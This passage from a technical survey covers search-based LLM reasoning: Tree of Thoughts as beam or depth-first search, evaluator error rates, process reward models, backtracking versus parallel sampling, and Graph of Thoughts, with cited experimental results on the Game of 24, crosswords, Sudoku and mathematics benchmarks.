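| 10 − 4 = 6 | 6, 9, 13 | sure, sure, maybe | 5 | Yes: 6 × (13 − 9) | kept |
| 9 + 10 = 19 | 4, 13, 19 | maybe, maybe, maybe | 3 | Yes: 4 × (19 − 13) | pruned |
| 4 × 9 = 36 | 10, 13, 36 | maybe, impossible, impossible | 1 | No | pruned |
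| 4 + 9 = 13 | 10, 13, 13 | impossible, impossible, impossible | 0 | No | pruned |

In the second round, the generator extends both of the states kept from the first. From 4, 4 and 10 it might propose 10 − 4 = 6 (left: 4, 6), 4 × 4 = 16 (left: 10, 16) and 4 + 4 = 8 (left: 8, 10). From 6, 9 and 13 it might propose 13 − 9 = 4 (left: 4, 6) and 9 − 6 = 3 (left: 3, 13). Only the two candidates that leave 4 and 6 can reach 24, and a competent evaluator keeps both. The third round produces 4 × 6 = 24, and a final model call writes the full solution as (13 − 9) × (10 − 4) = 24.

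Even in this successful run, the harness pruned a sound start, 9 + 10 = 19, in the first round because it could keep only two states. In the second round, it wasted one of its two places by keeping the same position twice, because two routes made the same two subtractions in a different order.

### The same procedure in the terms of heuristic search

Computer scientists studied this kind of procedure for decades before language models existed, and *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem* describes it in their terms. A classical search problem has a starting state, a successor function that returns the states reachable in one step, and a goal test that recognises a solution. Many search algorithms also use a heuristic, which estimates how far a state is from the goal. In Tree of Thoughts, the generator acts as the successor function and the evaluator supplies the heuristic.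 The goal test is separate from the evaluator. In the Game of 24, for example, a few lines of code can check whether an expression equals 24, even though the heuristic is a language model's estimate.

Some classical results about search no longer hold in Tree of Thoughts. Yao and colleagues describe one of their algorithms as breadth-first search, but it is really beam search, because it keeps a fixed number of states at each level, while ordinary breadth-first search keeps them all. The number of surviving states therefore grows in proportion to the depth of the tree instead of exponentially, but the search can never return to a pruned state, however badly the remaining branches turn out.

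The heuristic is also a different quantity. Classical algorithms such as A* add the cost so far, $g$, to an estimate of the remaining cost, $h$, and expand the state with the lowest total. If $h$ never overestimates the remaining cost, it is called admissible, and A* is then guaranteed to find the cheapest solution. An evaluator in Tree of Thoughts usually estimates the chance of success, $h_{\text{success}}$, for which higher is better. One can convert it into a cost with

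$$h_{\text{cost}}(s) = -\log h_{\text{success}}(s)$$

but the conversion doesn't make it admissible, because nothing stops a language model from being too pessimistic about a good state. Expanding a state twice can also give different successors, whereas most classical proofs assume that it gives the same ones. None of the implementations that the 2026 paper surveys calculates its heuristic from an explicit model of the problem. The case for any particular evaluator therefore has to come from experiments.

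### The 2023 results on the Game of 24

Yao and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 100 fairly hard puzzles, numbers 901 to 1,000 of the 1,362 that a website lists in order of how long people take to solve them. They used a temperature of 0.7.

| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought prompting | 4.0% |
| Direct answer | 7.3% |
| Self-consistency over 100 chains | 9.0% |
| Up to ten rounds of refinement with true error signals | 27% |
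| Best of 100 direct answers | 33% |
| Tree of Thoughts, breadth 1 | 45% |
| Best of 100 chains of thought | 49% |
| Tree of Thoughts, breadth 5 | 74% |

The two best-of-100 rows count a puzzle as solved if any of the 100 attempts was right, which assumes a perfect checker. The refinement baseline also had outside help, because the harness gave the model feedback on whether each equation was correct.

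About 60% of the chain-of-thought samples had already failed after the first equation, which was either invalid or made the puzzle unsolvable. The model commits to a step within a few tokens, such as "4 + 9", before it has worked out what would be left. With a breadth of 1, the harness keeps only one path, like a chain, but chooses each step from several candidates. That alone brought the success rate close to that of the best of 100 chains.

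If every puzzle had a 4% chance of success on each independent attempt, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed on $1 - 0.96^{100}$, or about 98%, of puzzles. The actual best-of-100 figure was 49%, so the successes must have been concentrated on the easier puzzles. For about half the set, another chain was very unlikely to succeed. The tree solved at least 25 puzzles that all 100 chains had missed.

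These scores are now mainly of historical interest, since GPT-OSS-20B got 78.3% of its answers right without a tree when Cheng and colleagues tested it on puzzles from the same list. Even in 2023, the tree's advantage was much smaller on ordinary questions. GPT-4 scored 90 with a simple tree and 86 with a chain on 100 school arithmetic problems, and 83 with the tree and 82 with the chain on 100 StrategyQA questions, which mostly test background knowledge.

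### How much the tree contributes

In theory, a tree should beat repeated guessing. If each of $T$ steps is right with probability $p$, regardless of the earlier steps, finding a correct complete chain takes $1/p^T$ attempts on average. If a perfect evaluator checks each step, the harness can resample that step until it is right, which takes $T/p$ steps in total on average. With $p = 0.4$, a three-step problem takes about 16 complete chains, or 47 steps, without the evaluator and 7.5 steps with it. A ten-step problem takes about 9,500 chains, or 95,000 steps, without it and 25 steps with it.

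This suggests that the tree should matter most for long problems with a reliable evaluator. The Game of 24 is short. The first step offers six pairs of numbers, the second three and the last one, and each pair can be combined into at most six results, so a puzzle allows at most 36 × 18 × 6 = 3,888 sequences of equations. A program can try them all almost instantly, and a model that guesses often enough also has a fair chance of finding a solution.

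Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4 without the tree. They asked it the same direct question repeatedly, with no record of earlier attempts, until a program confirmed an answer or the attempts ran out. GPT-4 solved 28% of the same 100 puzzles with up to 15 attempts, 42% with up to 25 and 70% with up to 150, close to the tree's 74%.

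Stechly and colleagues chose 150 attempts to match the cost of Tree of Thoughts. Yao and colleagues had reported $0.74 per puzzle for the tree and $0.47 for 100 chains of thought, so the tree cost about as much as 150 chains. But Stechly and colleagues used direct prompts, which get shorter answers. Yao and colleagues reported $0.13 for 100 direct prompts, so 150 would cost only about $0.20.

The tree's price is uncertain. In their cost table, Yao and colleagues list fewer prompt tokens and fewer reply tokens for the tree than for 100 chains, but a higher price. At the rates implied by the table's other rows, the tree's tokens would cost about $0.38, so either the price or a token count is probably wrong. Repeated guessing is cheaper than the tree at either price.

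The two studies also differ, for unexplained reasons, in how many puzzles direct answers solved. Yao and colleagues solved only 33% with the best of 100 answers, whereas Stechly and colleagues solved 42% with the best of 25. Yao and colleagues included five solved examples in their prompt and Stechly and colleagues included none, and the version of GPT-4 may have changed between the studies. Either difference could have made the guesses more varied.

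The comparison undermines the Game of 24 as evidence for trees, because most of the gain is also available from many low-compute guesses and a checker. Trees may still be useful elsewhere, since repeated guessing needs a program that can recognise a right answer, and the number of guesses can grow very fast with the length of the solution. Stechly and colleagues, however, think such techniques don't scale beyond the simplest toy problems. They attribute the tree's success to the classical search algorithm, which left GPT-4 with only the easier job of proposing and rating single steps.

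### Why the evaluator limits the tree

An evaluator can make two kinds of mistake. A false acceptance keeps a bad state, which uses up model calls and may displace a good one. A false rejection discards a good state, and beam search does not return to discarded states.

Stechly and colleagues measured both for GPT-4 by asking it to check 4,100 complete answers to the Game of 24. It accepted 10.4% of the wrong answers and rejected 20.7% of the right ones. Its overall accuracy of 87% is too low to filter its own answers reliably, because most of them are wrong. Stechly and colleagues found that GPT-4 solved 5% of the puzzles in a single attempt, so about 50 of 1,000 such answers would be right. At the error rates above, it would accept about 40 of those and 99 of the 950 wrong ones, so roughly 70% of the accepted answers would be wrong. When GPT-4 both wrote and checked answers in a loop of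 up to 15 rounds, it solved 3% of the puzzles, fewer than in a single attempt.

Checking improved when the prompt asked GPT-4 to reason before giving a verdict. False acceptances fell to 0.2% and false rejections to 4.3%, and the loop then solved 32% of the puzzles, compared with 38% when a program did the checking. The reasoning used 17 times as many output tokens and more than doubled the cost of verification. It also didn't make checking reliable on every task. In graph colouring, where the model must assign colours so that no two connected points match, GPT-4 rejected 95.8% of correct solutions without reasoning and 60.2% with it.

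Models may be especially poor at detecting their own mistakes. In a further test by Stechly and colleagues, GPT-4 correctly judged 95.5% of random expressions but only 71% of its own answers. A random expression usually evaluates to a number far from 24, whereas a model's own wrong answer tends to look like a solution. The evaluator in a tree of thoughts judges only answers of this plausible kind.

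Some of the evidence points towards the generator instead. Yao and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with the weaker GPT-3.5 in one or both roles. With GPT-4 generating and GPT-3.5 evaluating, the tree solved 64% of the puzzles, compared with 31% with the roles reversed and 19% with GPT-3.5 in both. The generator mattered far more here, but evaluation was easy, since judging whether two or three small numbers can make 24 takes only a little arithmetic. An evaluator can't select a good step that the generator never proposed, and a weak evaluator will discard good steps, so which of them limits performance depends on the task.

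#### The 90% threshold

Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, tested how accurate an evaluator has to be. A 13-billion-parameter code model wrote database queries, and short programs for school mathematics problems, using three methods: best-of-n with five samples (which they call re-ranking), iterative correction and tree search. Their simulated evaluator had access to the correct results. It gave the true score with a set probability and the reversed score otherwise.

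When that probability was 80% or below, tree search did worse than both simpler methods. At 90%, its results jumped and it overtook them. Iterative correction clearly outperformed best-of-n only at 100%.

Chen and colleagues then measured how often real models, used as evaluators, scored a correct program above a wrong one. Random guessing would give about 50%. GPT-4-Turbo reached 76.5% and 76.2% on two sets of database questions and 93.8% on school mathematics, but the researchers did not run it in the full search because of its cost. GPT-3.5-Turbo reached 67.0% on one of the database sets, Spider, and 90.0% when it was also given the result of running each query.

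Even with that help, tree search solved 66.0% of the Spider questions, compared with 67.0% for best-of-n. On the other database set, Bird, tree search took 263 seconds per question and best-of-n took 18. Chen and colleagues examined the 28 Spider questions that, with their strongest evaluator, best-of-n got right and tree search got wrong. In 17 of them, the evaluator had scored a wrong program above a right one. Once a wrong partial program received a high score, the search hardly explored anything else.

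The 90% figure is a rough guide because it comes from one fairly weak generator and from simulated errors scattered at random. A real evaluator's errors are likely to repeat, since an evaluator that accepts a plausible mistake once will probably accept it again, so asking for three verdicts helps less than it would with random errors. Even with a perfect evaluator, tree search produced a statistically significant gain over best-of-n on Spider (76.2% against 71.0%), but not on Bird or the mathematics problems.

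The survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026), by Wei, Zhang and colleagues, takes a compatible view. They recommend tree search where a program can reliably check final answers or the evaluator is highly accurate, as in mathematics with numerical answers or code with tests. They cite gains of 10 to 40% over greedy decoding in such areas. But greedy decoding produces a single answer, so these figures don't separate the effect of the tree from the effect of using more computation.

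#### Models trained to score steps

A process reward model, which is trained to score each step of a solution, can guide the tree search in place of a general model prompted to judge its own steps with verdicts such as "sure" and "maybe".

Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) tested several search methods with one such scorer on 23 sets of mathematics problems in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*. Both the generator and the scorer were small Qwen models. Best-of-8, which chose the solution whose last step scored highest, averaged 72.7% accuracy. The most accurate tree method, a beam search with a breadth of 4, averaged 71.9%. The difference was not significant, but the tree methods generated considerably more tokens. A search that always extended the highest-scoring state anywhere in the tree averaged 46.0%.

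At least one of the eight independent chains was right 79.8% of the time, so the scorer missed an available correct answer in about 7% of cases. It was also less reliable in the middle of a solution. Its score's correlation with the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end, but about 0.37 ten steps earlier. Tree search has to use those early scores to prune, whereas best-of-n can ignore them.

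Deciding what a step's score should measure is part of the difficulty. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) examines a common way to label training data, in which a step gets a high label if the solutions that continue from it tend to succeed. A wrong step can then get a high label because the model later corrected it, and a correct step can get a low one because the model later made a mistake. The paper treats both as noise, which is right when training a scorer to find errors. But if a search only needs a correct final answer, a wrong step that the model will reliably repair may well deserve its high score.

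Scorers can also reject steps that should be kept. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) collected steps by data-analysis agents that contained an error but still led to a correct answer. Existing scorers often treated these errors as fatal, so a search guided by their scores would prune paths that lead to correct answers.

*GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) measured how much worse a scorer performs without access to later steps. Given only the problem and the steps so far, the scorer located the first error correctly in 49.2% of cases, picked the wrong step in 37.6% and missed the error altogether in 13.2%. Adding the later steps cut the share of wrong picks to 15.7%, largely because the scorer no longer flagged useful detours as errors.

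Their scorer receives the later steps as well as its own earlier verdicts. They tested it on ProcessBench, in which a model must find the earliest error in a mathematical solution or conclude that there is none (*Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, 2026). On a measure that combines accuracy on flawed and flawless solutions, the 14-billion-parameter version scored 75.8, compared with 74.3 for an earlier specialised scorer and 87.9 for OpenAI's o1-mini, a general reasoning model with no special training for the task. The new scorer did better than o1-mini on another benchmark, PRMBench.

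When a tree search decides which candidates to prune, it hasn't yet generated the later steps that would help the scorer judge them. Zhang and colleagues therefore have the harness extend each candidate to a complete solution before scoring it, and they acknowledge that this takes more computation. Chen and colleagues did the same with programs, after finding in preliminary tests that models struggled to judge unfinished ones. Generating a full solution at every branch removes much of the saving expected from pruning, and best-of-n could use the same tokens to generate more independent answers.

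## Backtracking from flawed intermediate outputs

Some mistakes become apparent only after the model has built several more steps on them. Beam search never returns to earlier states, so it can't recover if every state it keeps contains the same early mistake.

### Depth-first search with a threshold

The depth-first search of Yao and colleagues can backtrack because the harness stores the untried candidates at every state along the current path. Instead of a breadth limit, the search uses a threshold $v_{th}$ and extends a state only if its score is higher.

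1. The generator proposes next thoughts from the current state, and the harness sorts them with the most promising first.
2. The evaluator scores the first candidate. If the score is at or below $v_{th}$, the harness discards the candidate and moves to the next one on the list.
3. If the score is above $v_{th}$, the candidate becomes the current state, and the procedure starts again from step 1.
4. When a solution is complete, the harness records it.
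5. When a solution is complete or a list is empty, the harness returns to the parent state and tries the next candidate there.

Beam search keeps only the highest-ranked states, whereas depth-first search with a threshold keeps every state that scores above a fixed value. In the worked example with 4, 9, 10 and 13, a depth-first search with a threshold of 0 would have kept 9 + 10 = 19, the sound first step that beam search pruned, and tried it third if the first two had failed. It would also have discarded 4 + 9 = 13, which scored 0, and never returned to it, so a state rejected by mistake is lost permanently, as in beam search.

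A false acceptance can waste a lot of time, because the harness leaves a doomed state only after exhausting everything below it. If each state has three acceptable continuations and the doomed state is five steps from the end, the harness may explore up to 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 363 further states.

### A return in a mini crossword

Yao and colleagues tested depth-first search with GPT-4 on 5×5 crosswords, which have five clues across and five down. Each thought is a word for one clue. Later thoughts can't change words or letters already in the grid, so a path has at most ten steps. Before each step, the harness turns the words already filled in into letter patterns for the remaining clues. It then asks GPT-4 five times for words that fit, each with a confidence level, and merges the replies into one sorted list. To evaluate a state, GPT-4 judges for each remaining clue whether any word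 could still fit. If it finds a clue that no word could fit, the harness prunes the state.

One path in their paper has "motor" in the second row and "tasks" in the first. The first down clue is "To heap", and its pattern at this point is "tm" followed by three blanks. Another word then puts an s at the start of the fourth row:

```
t a s k s
m o t o r
_ _ _ _ _
s _ _ _ _
_ _ _ _ _
```

GPT-4 judges that no word for "To heap" can fit the new pattern. The harness drops this state, returns to its parent and tries the parent's next candidate.

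The verdict was right, but the last word was probably not the mistake. "Amass" answers the clue and agrees with both the m and the s. The wrong letter is the t from "tasks", which is still there after the harness backtracks. To remove it, the harness has to work through the rest of the parent's list and then go back another step. Computer scientists call this chronological backtracking, because it undoes the latest step whatever caused the failure. Some classical solvers jump straight back to the step that caused the failure, but this requires identifying that step. The crossing letters would reveal it in a crossword, but the harness would depend on the evaluator to locate the mistake in a written argument.

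### What pruning and backtracking contributed

The crossword experiment covered 20 games, so each game accounts for five percentage points in the last column. The search stopped after 100 steps, and the harness submitted the deepest state the search had reached, or the earliest if several tied.

| Method | Letters correct | Words correct | Games solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 38.7% | 14% | 0% |
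| Chain-of-thought prompting | 40.6% | 15.6% | 1% |
| Tree of Thoughts without backtracking | 54.6% | 20% | 5% |
| Tree of Thoughts without pruning | 65.4% | 41.5% | 5% |
| Tree of Thoughts | 78% | 60% | 20% |
| Tree of Thoughts, best state chosen with the answer key | 82.4% | 67.5% | 35% |

The drop from 60% to 20% of words may not come entirely from removing backtracking, because the two versions differed in other ways. The version without backtracking kept filling in the most promising clue for at most 20 steps, a fifth of the full search's limit, and it could overwrite earlier words. Yao and colleagues did not run it five times from scratch to match the number of steps, so some of the gap may come from the smaller step limit.

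The version without pruning still returned to earlier states, but it spent many of its 100 steps exploring continuations of states that could not lead to a solution. It found correct solutions to four games but submitted only one of them. The submission rule probably explains this, since without pruning the first path can often run deep before it gets stuck, and later, better grids are no deeper.

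The full method could not solve three of those four games within 100 steps, which suggests that pruning sometimes removed the path to the answer. GPT-4 could rule out a clue even when the grid was correct, because small crosswords use rare words. For example, it took "agend", an obsolete form of "agendum", for a misspelling of "agenda". Yao and colleagues suggest letting the evaluator look words up, which would reduce these false rejections. On average, pruning still helped a good deal.

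### Long's Sudoku solver

*Large Language Model Guided Tree-of-Thought* (Long, 2023) described a similar system in the same month, but with ordinary code in place of the model's own judgement. A checker tests each partly filled Sudoku grid against the rules, a memory stores every grid so far, and a controller decides when to backtrack. The controller returns to the parent grid if the current grid breaks a rule or if the search has already explored more than five continuations of it. The limit matters because a grid can obey every rule and still be impossible to complete.

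Long tested the system with GPT-3.5 on ten puzzles each of three sizes, in which every row and column had to contain each number once. Within 100 rounds, the system solved all ten 3×3 puzzles, nine of the 4×4 puzzles and eight of the 5×5 puzzles. Prompts with worked examples solved nine, five and five. The results show that rollback with a rule checker works, but not that it beats repeated guessing, because the samples are small and the baselines had one attempt while the system had up to 100 calls. Long suspected that the system failed when the controller could not tell whether a valid grid could still be completed. He also proposed training a controller that could go back several levels at once, but did not test one.

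### How much checking helps over ten steps

Ten steps that are each right with probability 0.8 all succeed with a probability of only 0.11 if nobody checks them. Suppose instead that a perfect checker judges each step immediately and the model has three tries at each. A step then fails only if all three tries are wrong, so the probability of finishing correctly is

$$(1 - 0.2^3)^{10} \approx 0.92$$

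The model proposes about 12 steps on average instead of ten, so the extra reliability is very cheap.

Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning*, analysed imperfect checkers. Let $\mu$ be the probability that a proposed step is right, $e_+$ the share of wrong steps that the checker accepts, and $e_-$ the share of right steps that it rejects. After a rejection, the model tries again from the same state, as often as necessary. The probability of getting all $n$ steps right is then

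$$P(n) = \left(\frac{\mu(1-e_-)}{\mu(1-e_-) + (1-\mu)e_+}\right)^n$$

where the fraction is the share of right steps among the accepted ones. For a checker that misses 30% of errors but never rejects a right step, this gives $(0.8/0.86)^{10} \approx 0.49$. The unlimited tries contribute almost nothing. With only three tries per step, the figure is still 0.47, because the failures come from wrong steps that get through on the first or second try. A better checker would help far more than a larger allowance of tries.

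False rejections also lower accuracy in this model, even with unlimited retries. If the same checker also rejects 30% of right steps, the probability falls from 0.49 to 0.36, because each needless retry may produce a wrong step that the checker accepts. Yu and colleagues proved that retrying beats not checking at all exactly when the checker's two error rates satisfy $e_+ + e_- < 1$, meaning its verdicts are better than chance. A checker that misses 30% of errors and rejects 70% of right steps brings the probability back to 0.11.

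These figures depend on several assumptions:

- Every try is independent and has the same 0.8 chance of being right.
- A wrong step that the checker accepts ruins the answer.
- The rejected attempt has no effect on the next one, which is doubtful if the harness leaves it in the prompt, given how strongly wrong drafts pulled later answers towards them in the work of Cheng and colleagues.

The independence of retries matters most. Suppose the model never gets one step in ten right, however often it tries, and gets the others right 89% of the time. Its average is still 80%, but with a perfect checker and three tries per step, the probability of finishing is 0.34 instead of 0.92. In an extension of their analysis, Yu and colleagues similarly find that when a rejection lowers the chance that the next try is right, the checker has to make fewer false rejections for retrying to help.

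### When a mistake shows only several steps later

Retrying the current step can't fix an error in an earlier step that the checker accepted. Yu and colleagues therefore analysed a depth-first version in which the harness rejects a state's last step after $m$ failed tries to extend it. Each rejection counts as a failed try at the parent state, so the harness can go back several levels.

Backtracking helps only if the checker rejects steps from doomed states more often than steps from sound ones. In the example with the 30% miss rate, it rejects 14% of steps from sound states. If it rejects 80% of steps from doomed states, because the contradiction is starting to show, and the limit is three tries, Yu and colleagues' recursion gives a probability of 0.85, up from 0.47, and the model proposes about 16 steps on average. If the checker rejects only 14% of steps from doomed states too, the probability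 is 0.48, so backtracking barely helps.

Most of the remaining failures in the 0.85 case are mistakes in the last few steps, with no later steps to expose them. Under these assumptions, the probability also hardly falls further as the problem gets longer, because an early mistake almost always leads to a dead end. If $m$ is too small, the harness abandons sound states after a little bad luck, and if $m$ is too large, the search spends too long on flawed ones.

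Yu and colleagues tested backtracking on very small models of 1 to 16 million parameters, trained from scratch on Sudoku and integer multiplication. Returning to earlier states worked better than retrying the current step on Sudoku, but not on multiplication. They attribute the difference to how easy the errors are to detect. A wrong digit in a Sudoku grid soon breaks a rule, whereas a wrong partial sum looks like any other number, and the model can find the mistake only by redoing the earlier steps. Many written arguments probably resemble multiplication in this respect, though the experiments did not include natural language.

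The same delay can hurt a good branch. Madahar (2025), in *Lateral Tree-of-Thoughts Surpasses ToT by Incorporating Logically-Consistent, Low-Utility Candidates*, describes an early score as

$$v(x) = \mu(x) - \lambda\,\Delta(x) + \varepsilon$$

where $\mu(x)$ is what the branch would eventually be worth, $\Delta(x)$ is the number of steps before this becomes visible, $\lambda$ is the evaluator's bias towards quick results, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. A branch that needs four more steps to pay off can therefore score below the cut-off and disappear. Madahar's remedy is a separate pool for candidates that are logically consistent but score poorly. The harness extends each of them a little, checks whether its score is rising, and suspends the ones that survive but don't yet qualify, so that a later phase can resume them. Madahar reports accuracy equal to or better than ordinary Tree of Thoughts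 at equal compute on mathematics, code and the Game of 24.

### Running out of states to return to

A harness can return only to states it has kept, but keeping many of them leaves fewer tokens for each. *Beyond Fixed Budgets* (Mahila, Maurya et al., 2026) compares two tree methods that err in opposite directions.

DPTS (Dynamic Parallel Tree Search) is a form of Monte Carlo tree search. It repeatedly chooses a state, extends it, and passes the resulting scores back up the tree, so a state's value depends on the scores of the states that follow it. Early values are unreliable, and the method needs many trial continuations to identify which states are worth extending further. SSDP (Semantic Similarity Dynamic Pruning) saves tokens by turning new thoughts into vectors that represent their meaning and merging siblings whose similarity exceeds 0.75. It permanently discards the merged thought's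 unexplored continuations.

Mahila and colleagues ran both methods with two small Llama models on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school arithmetic problems, and Math500, a set of 500 harder problems. The table shows the percentage of problems on which the 3-billion-parameter model reached any final answer, right or wrong.

| Problems and method | 3,000 tokens | 5,000 tokens | 8,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
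|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math500, DPTS | 29.4 | 52.2 | 66.2 | 71.2 |
| Math500, SSDP | 68.8 | 79.4 | 84.0 | 81.8 |
| GSM8K, DPTS | 50.0 | 62.9 | 67.6 | 69.7 |
| GSM8K, SSDP | 42.7 | 42.4 | 43.4 | 41.7 |

With 3,000 tokens, DPTS ran out of budget before completing a single solution on most Math500 problems, and the 8-billion-parameter model did slightly worse, at 26.0%. Raising the budget from 3,000 to 10,000 tokens increased the smaller model's accuracy on Math500 from 23.4% to 45.5%.

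SSDP had the opposite problem on GSM8K. With the smaller model, 1,308 of the 1,319 searches ended because no state remained to extend, which Mahila and colleagues call frontier depletion. More than half of the searches ended without an answer. SSDP used about 2,000 tokens or less on average, whatever the budget.

An empty frontier doesn't always mean the search failed. The larger model also ended almost every GSM8K search with an empty frontier, but it had already reached an answer on about 94% of the problems. Mahila and colleagues suggest that a smaller model's vectors lie closer together, so a fixed similarity threshold merges different ideas. They kept the original settings for both methods, and a stricter merging rule for the smaller model might have prevented much of the collapse. They also didn't compare either method with independent chains, so the results show how trees can fail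 but not whether a tree was worth using on these problems.

### Returning inside a single chain

A reasoning model that backtracks within its own chain has no stored list of states, so it has to reconstruct the earlier state from its own text.

Reconstruction can fail even when the model's strategy is sensible. *BeyondBench* (2025) compared a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with and without its thinking mode on a 9×9 Sudoku with 45 empty cells. The model filled in 28 cells correctly with thinking and 12 without. In thinking mode, it then tried to backtrack but lost track of which cells it had filled in, a record that Long's memory module would have kept. This single case from one small model illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

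The influence of earlier answers on later ones is also visible in the model's attention. Gu and colleagues examined what Qwen3-14B attended to while answering a mathematics question for the seventh time in one conversation. It attended to matching passages in all the previous answers, whether they were right or wrong. This kind of copying helps a model continue a pattern, but is harmful when the pattern is a mistake.

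*Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) found backtracking in models that reason through internal vectors instead of written text. On 32% of multiple-choice questions, the model settled on one answer for at least three steps and then switched to another for at least three. Accuracy was 34% higher on these questions than on the rest. In 72% of the switches, compared with 25% expected by chance, the abandoned answer was the wrong option closest in meaning to the question, which suggests that the model was rejecting superficially plausible answers. But only 52% of switches ended at the correct answer, and the questions that prompted a switch may have differed from the others, so switching may not have caused the higher accuracy.

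### Backtracking and parallel sampling at equal compute

A model that backtracks uses tokens it could have used for independent attempts. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches in small models trained from scratch on CountDown, the Game of 24 with a variable target, and on hard 9×9 Sudoku. The backtracking models learned from complete records of a depth-first search, including its wrong turns. The direct models learned only from the correct solutions in those records and sampled several answers at test time. A problem counted as solved if any sample was right, which is reasonable for puzzles that a program can check.

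Qin and colleagues matched single long chains with sets of separate samples by arithmetic operations, not tokens. Each new token depends on all the earlier ones, so part of the computation grows with the square of the length. By their formula, a 4,096-token chain from the 17-million-parameter CountDown model takes about as many operations as 11 separate 512-token samples, though it has only eight times as many tokens as one sample.

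On CountDown, the direct model won at every budget. On Sudoku, the backtracking model won, although its lead shrank as the budget grew. Qin and colleagues investigated several causes:

- **Imitation.** The CountDown backtracking model copied the search it had learned from, which solved only 57% of the training puzzles. Larger models did no better, whereas larger direct models improved.
- **Wordiness.** The model wrote out steps that it could have worked out silently. When Qin and colleagues removed one search step from the training records, the number of test puzzles solved at the largest budget rose from 102 to 124 out of 200, about level with the direct model.
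- **Depth.** A CountDown puzzle takes three steps, and a hard Sudoku has 50 to 60 empty cells. When Qin and colleagues joined two CountDown puzzles into one, the direct model's lead shrank and sometimes reversed. Filling in ten more Sudoku cells beforehand reduced the backtracking model's lead for the 38-million-parameter models, but the results for the 17-million-parameter ones were unclear.

The depth result fits the earlier calculations, since each independent sample has to get every step right in one attempt. The result also depends on the checker. When Qin and colleagues replaced it with a majority vote on CountDown, the direct model did about as well as with a single attempt, partly because different correct solutions split the vote, as in the Game of 24.

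Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers instead of training it to copy examples, changed the CountDown result. The backtracking model then solved nearly 70% of the test puzzles, more than the search it had originally copied, and its pattern of mistakes no longer matched that search. The direct model became much better on its first attempt, but its answers became less varied, so further samples helped little. In Yu and colleagues' small models, however, reinforcement learning reduced false rejections but increased false acceptances, so the models became more lenient without getting better at telling right steps from wrong ones. Rejecting right steps uses up a limited training budget, so leniency can help even when it lets errors through.

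Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025), in *Let Me Think!*, identified a type of problem for which sampling short chains in parallel is impractical. The model receives a list of connections between points and must decide which of two targets is linked to the start. In one version, the path has $d$ junctions, each with a short route and a route twice as long to the next junction, and the model can't tell them apart in advance. A chain long enough for the detours almost always succeeds. A chain somewhat longer than the shortest path, but too short for the usual number of detours, does little better than guessing. Mirtaheri and colleagues proved, for a simplified model of chain-of-thought reasoning, that the number of these shorter chains needed for a reliable majority vote grows exponentially with $d$. In their experiments, both a small transformer trained for the task and a 32-billion-parameter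 reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 needed many more samples to make up for a slightly shorter chain. The result supports giving a model room to recover from a wrong turn, but it is little evidence about chains that already have enough room.

Results for general-purpose models are mixed:

- *L1* (2025), which trains reasoning models to control the length of their thinking, found that a majority vote over several chains was almost always worse than one longer chain with the same number of tokens.
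- *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested tasks that require a long series of simple operations. Gemma 3 without thinking, voting over as many samples as the thinking version's tokens would pay for, improved only slightly and stayed well behind the thinking version.
- *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) compared one attempt with reasoning to eight without it on three sets of programming problems. The eight attempts came within 0.2 points on MBPP+ and took less than half the time and energy. On HumanEval+, the single reasoning attempt was 1.3 points better and faster too. On LiveCodeBench, the eight attempts were 1.3 points better at a similar cost.

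The first two comparisons used majority votes, which can't pick out a correct answer that only a few samples contain. The programming comparison used tests to choose among the attempts, and parallel sampling fared much better there, as it did on CountDown.

Gu and colleagues found that parallel sampling beat sequential attempts, but they matched the number of complete solutions rather than compute. The sequential runs probably used fewer tokens, because the models thought for less time when their earlier answers were in the prompt. The gap also depended on the feedback. When the model received the errors from every test, including the hidden ones used for grading, sequential attempts caught up with parallel ones for Gemini 2.5 Flash and a 14-billion-parameter distilled model, but not for a 7-billion-parameter one. With only the public tests, a chain could stop at a program that passed them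 and failed the hidden ones, or get stuck on one failing case. On one problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro submitted the same program in its fifth, seventh and eighth attempts.

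## Graph of Thoughts: merging and reworking partial results

Graph of Thoughts can combine two branches that are each partly right, whereas pruning and backtracking can remove a bad branch but can't merge good parts from several. Published experiments show clear gains on tasks that split into independent parts. There is much less evidence on whether merging rival versions of a whole text helps.

### Thoughts, edges and transformations

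Besta and colleagues define Graph of Thoughts as a tuple $(G, \mathcal{T}, \mathcal{E}, \mathcal{R})$:

- $G = (V, E)$ is the reasoning so far, with thoughts as vertices $V$ and the dependencies between them as directed edges $E$.
- $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of transformations that can change the graph.
- $\mathcal{E}$ is the evaluator, which scores a thought. It can take the whole graph into account, because some scores only make sense relative to other thoughts.
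- $\mathcal{R}$ is a ranking function that returns the $h$ best thoughts, usually those with the highest scores.

A transformation turns the graph $(V, E)$ into $(V', E')$, where

$$V' = (V \cup V^+) \setminus V^-, \qquad E' = (E \cup E^+) \setminus E^-$$

Here $V^+$ and $E^+$ are the thoughts and edges a transformation adds, and $V^-$ and $E^-$ are those it removes, for instance to save space in the context. The main transformations only add to the graph.

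| Transformation | Thoughts added | Edges added | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | $v_1^+, \dots, v_k^+$ | $(v, v_1^+), \dots, (v, v_k^+)$ | sort the same list five times |
| Aggregation | $v^+$ | $(v_1, v^+), \dots, (v_k, v^+)$ | merge two sorted lists into one |
| Refinement | none | $(v, v)$ | correct a badly sorted list |

Generation alone can build only chains and trees, because every new thought has a single parent.

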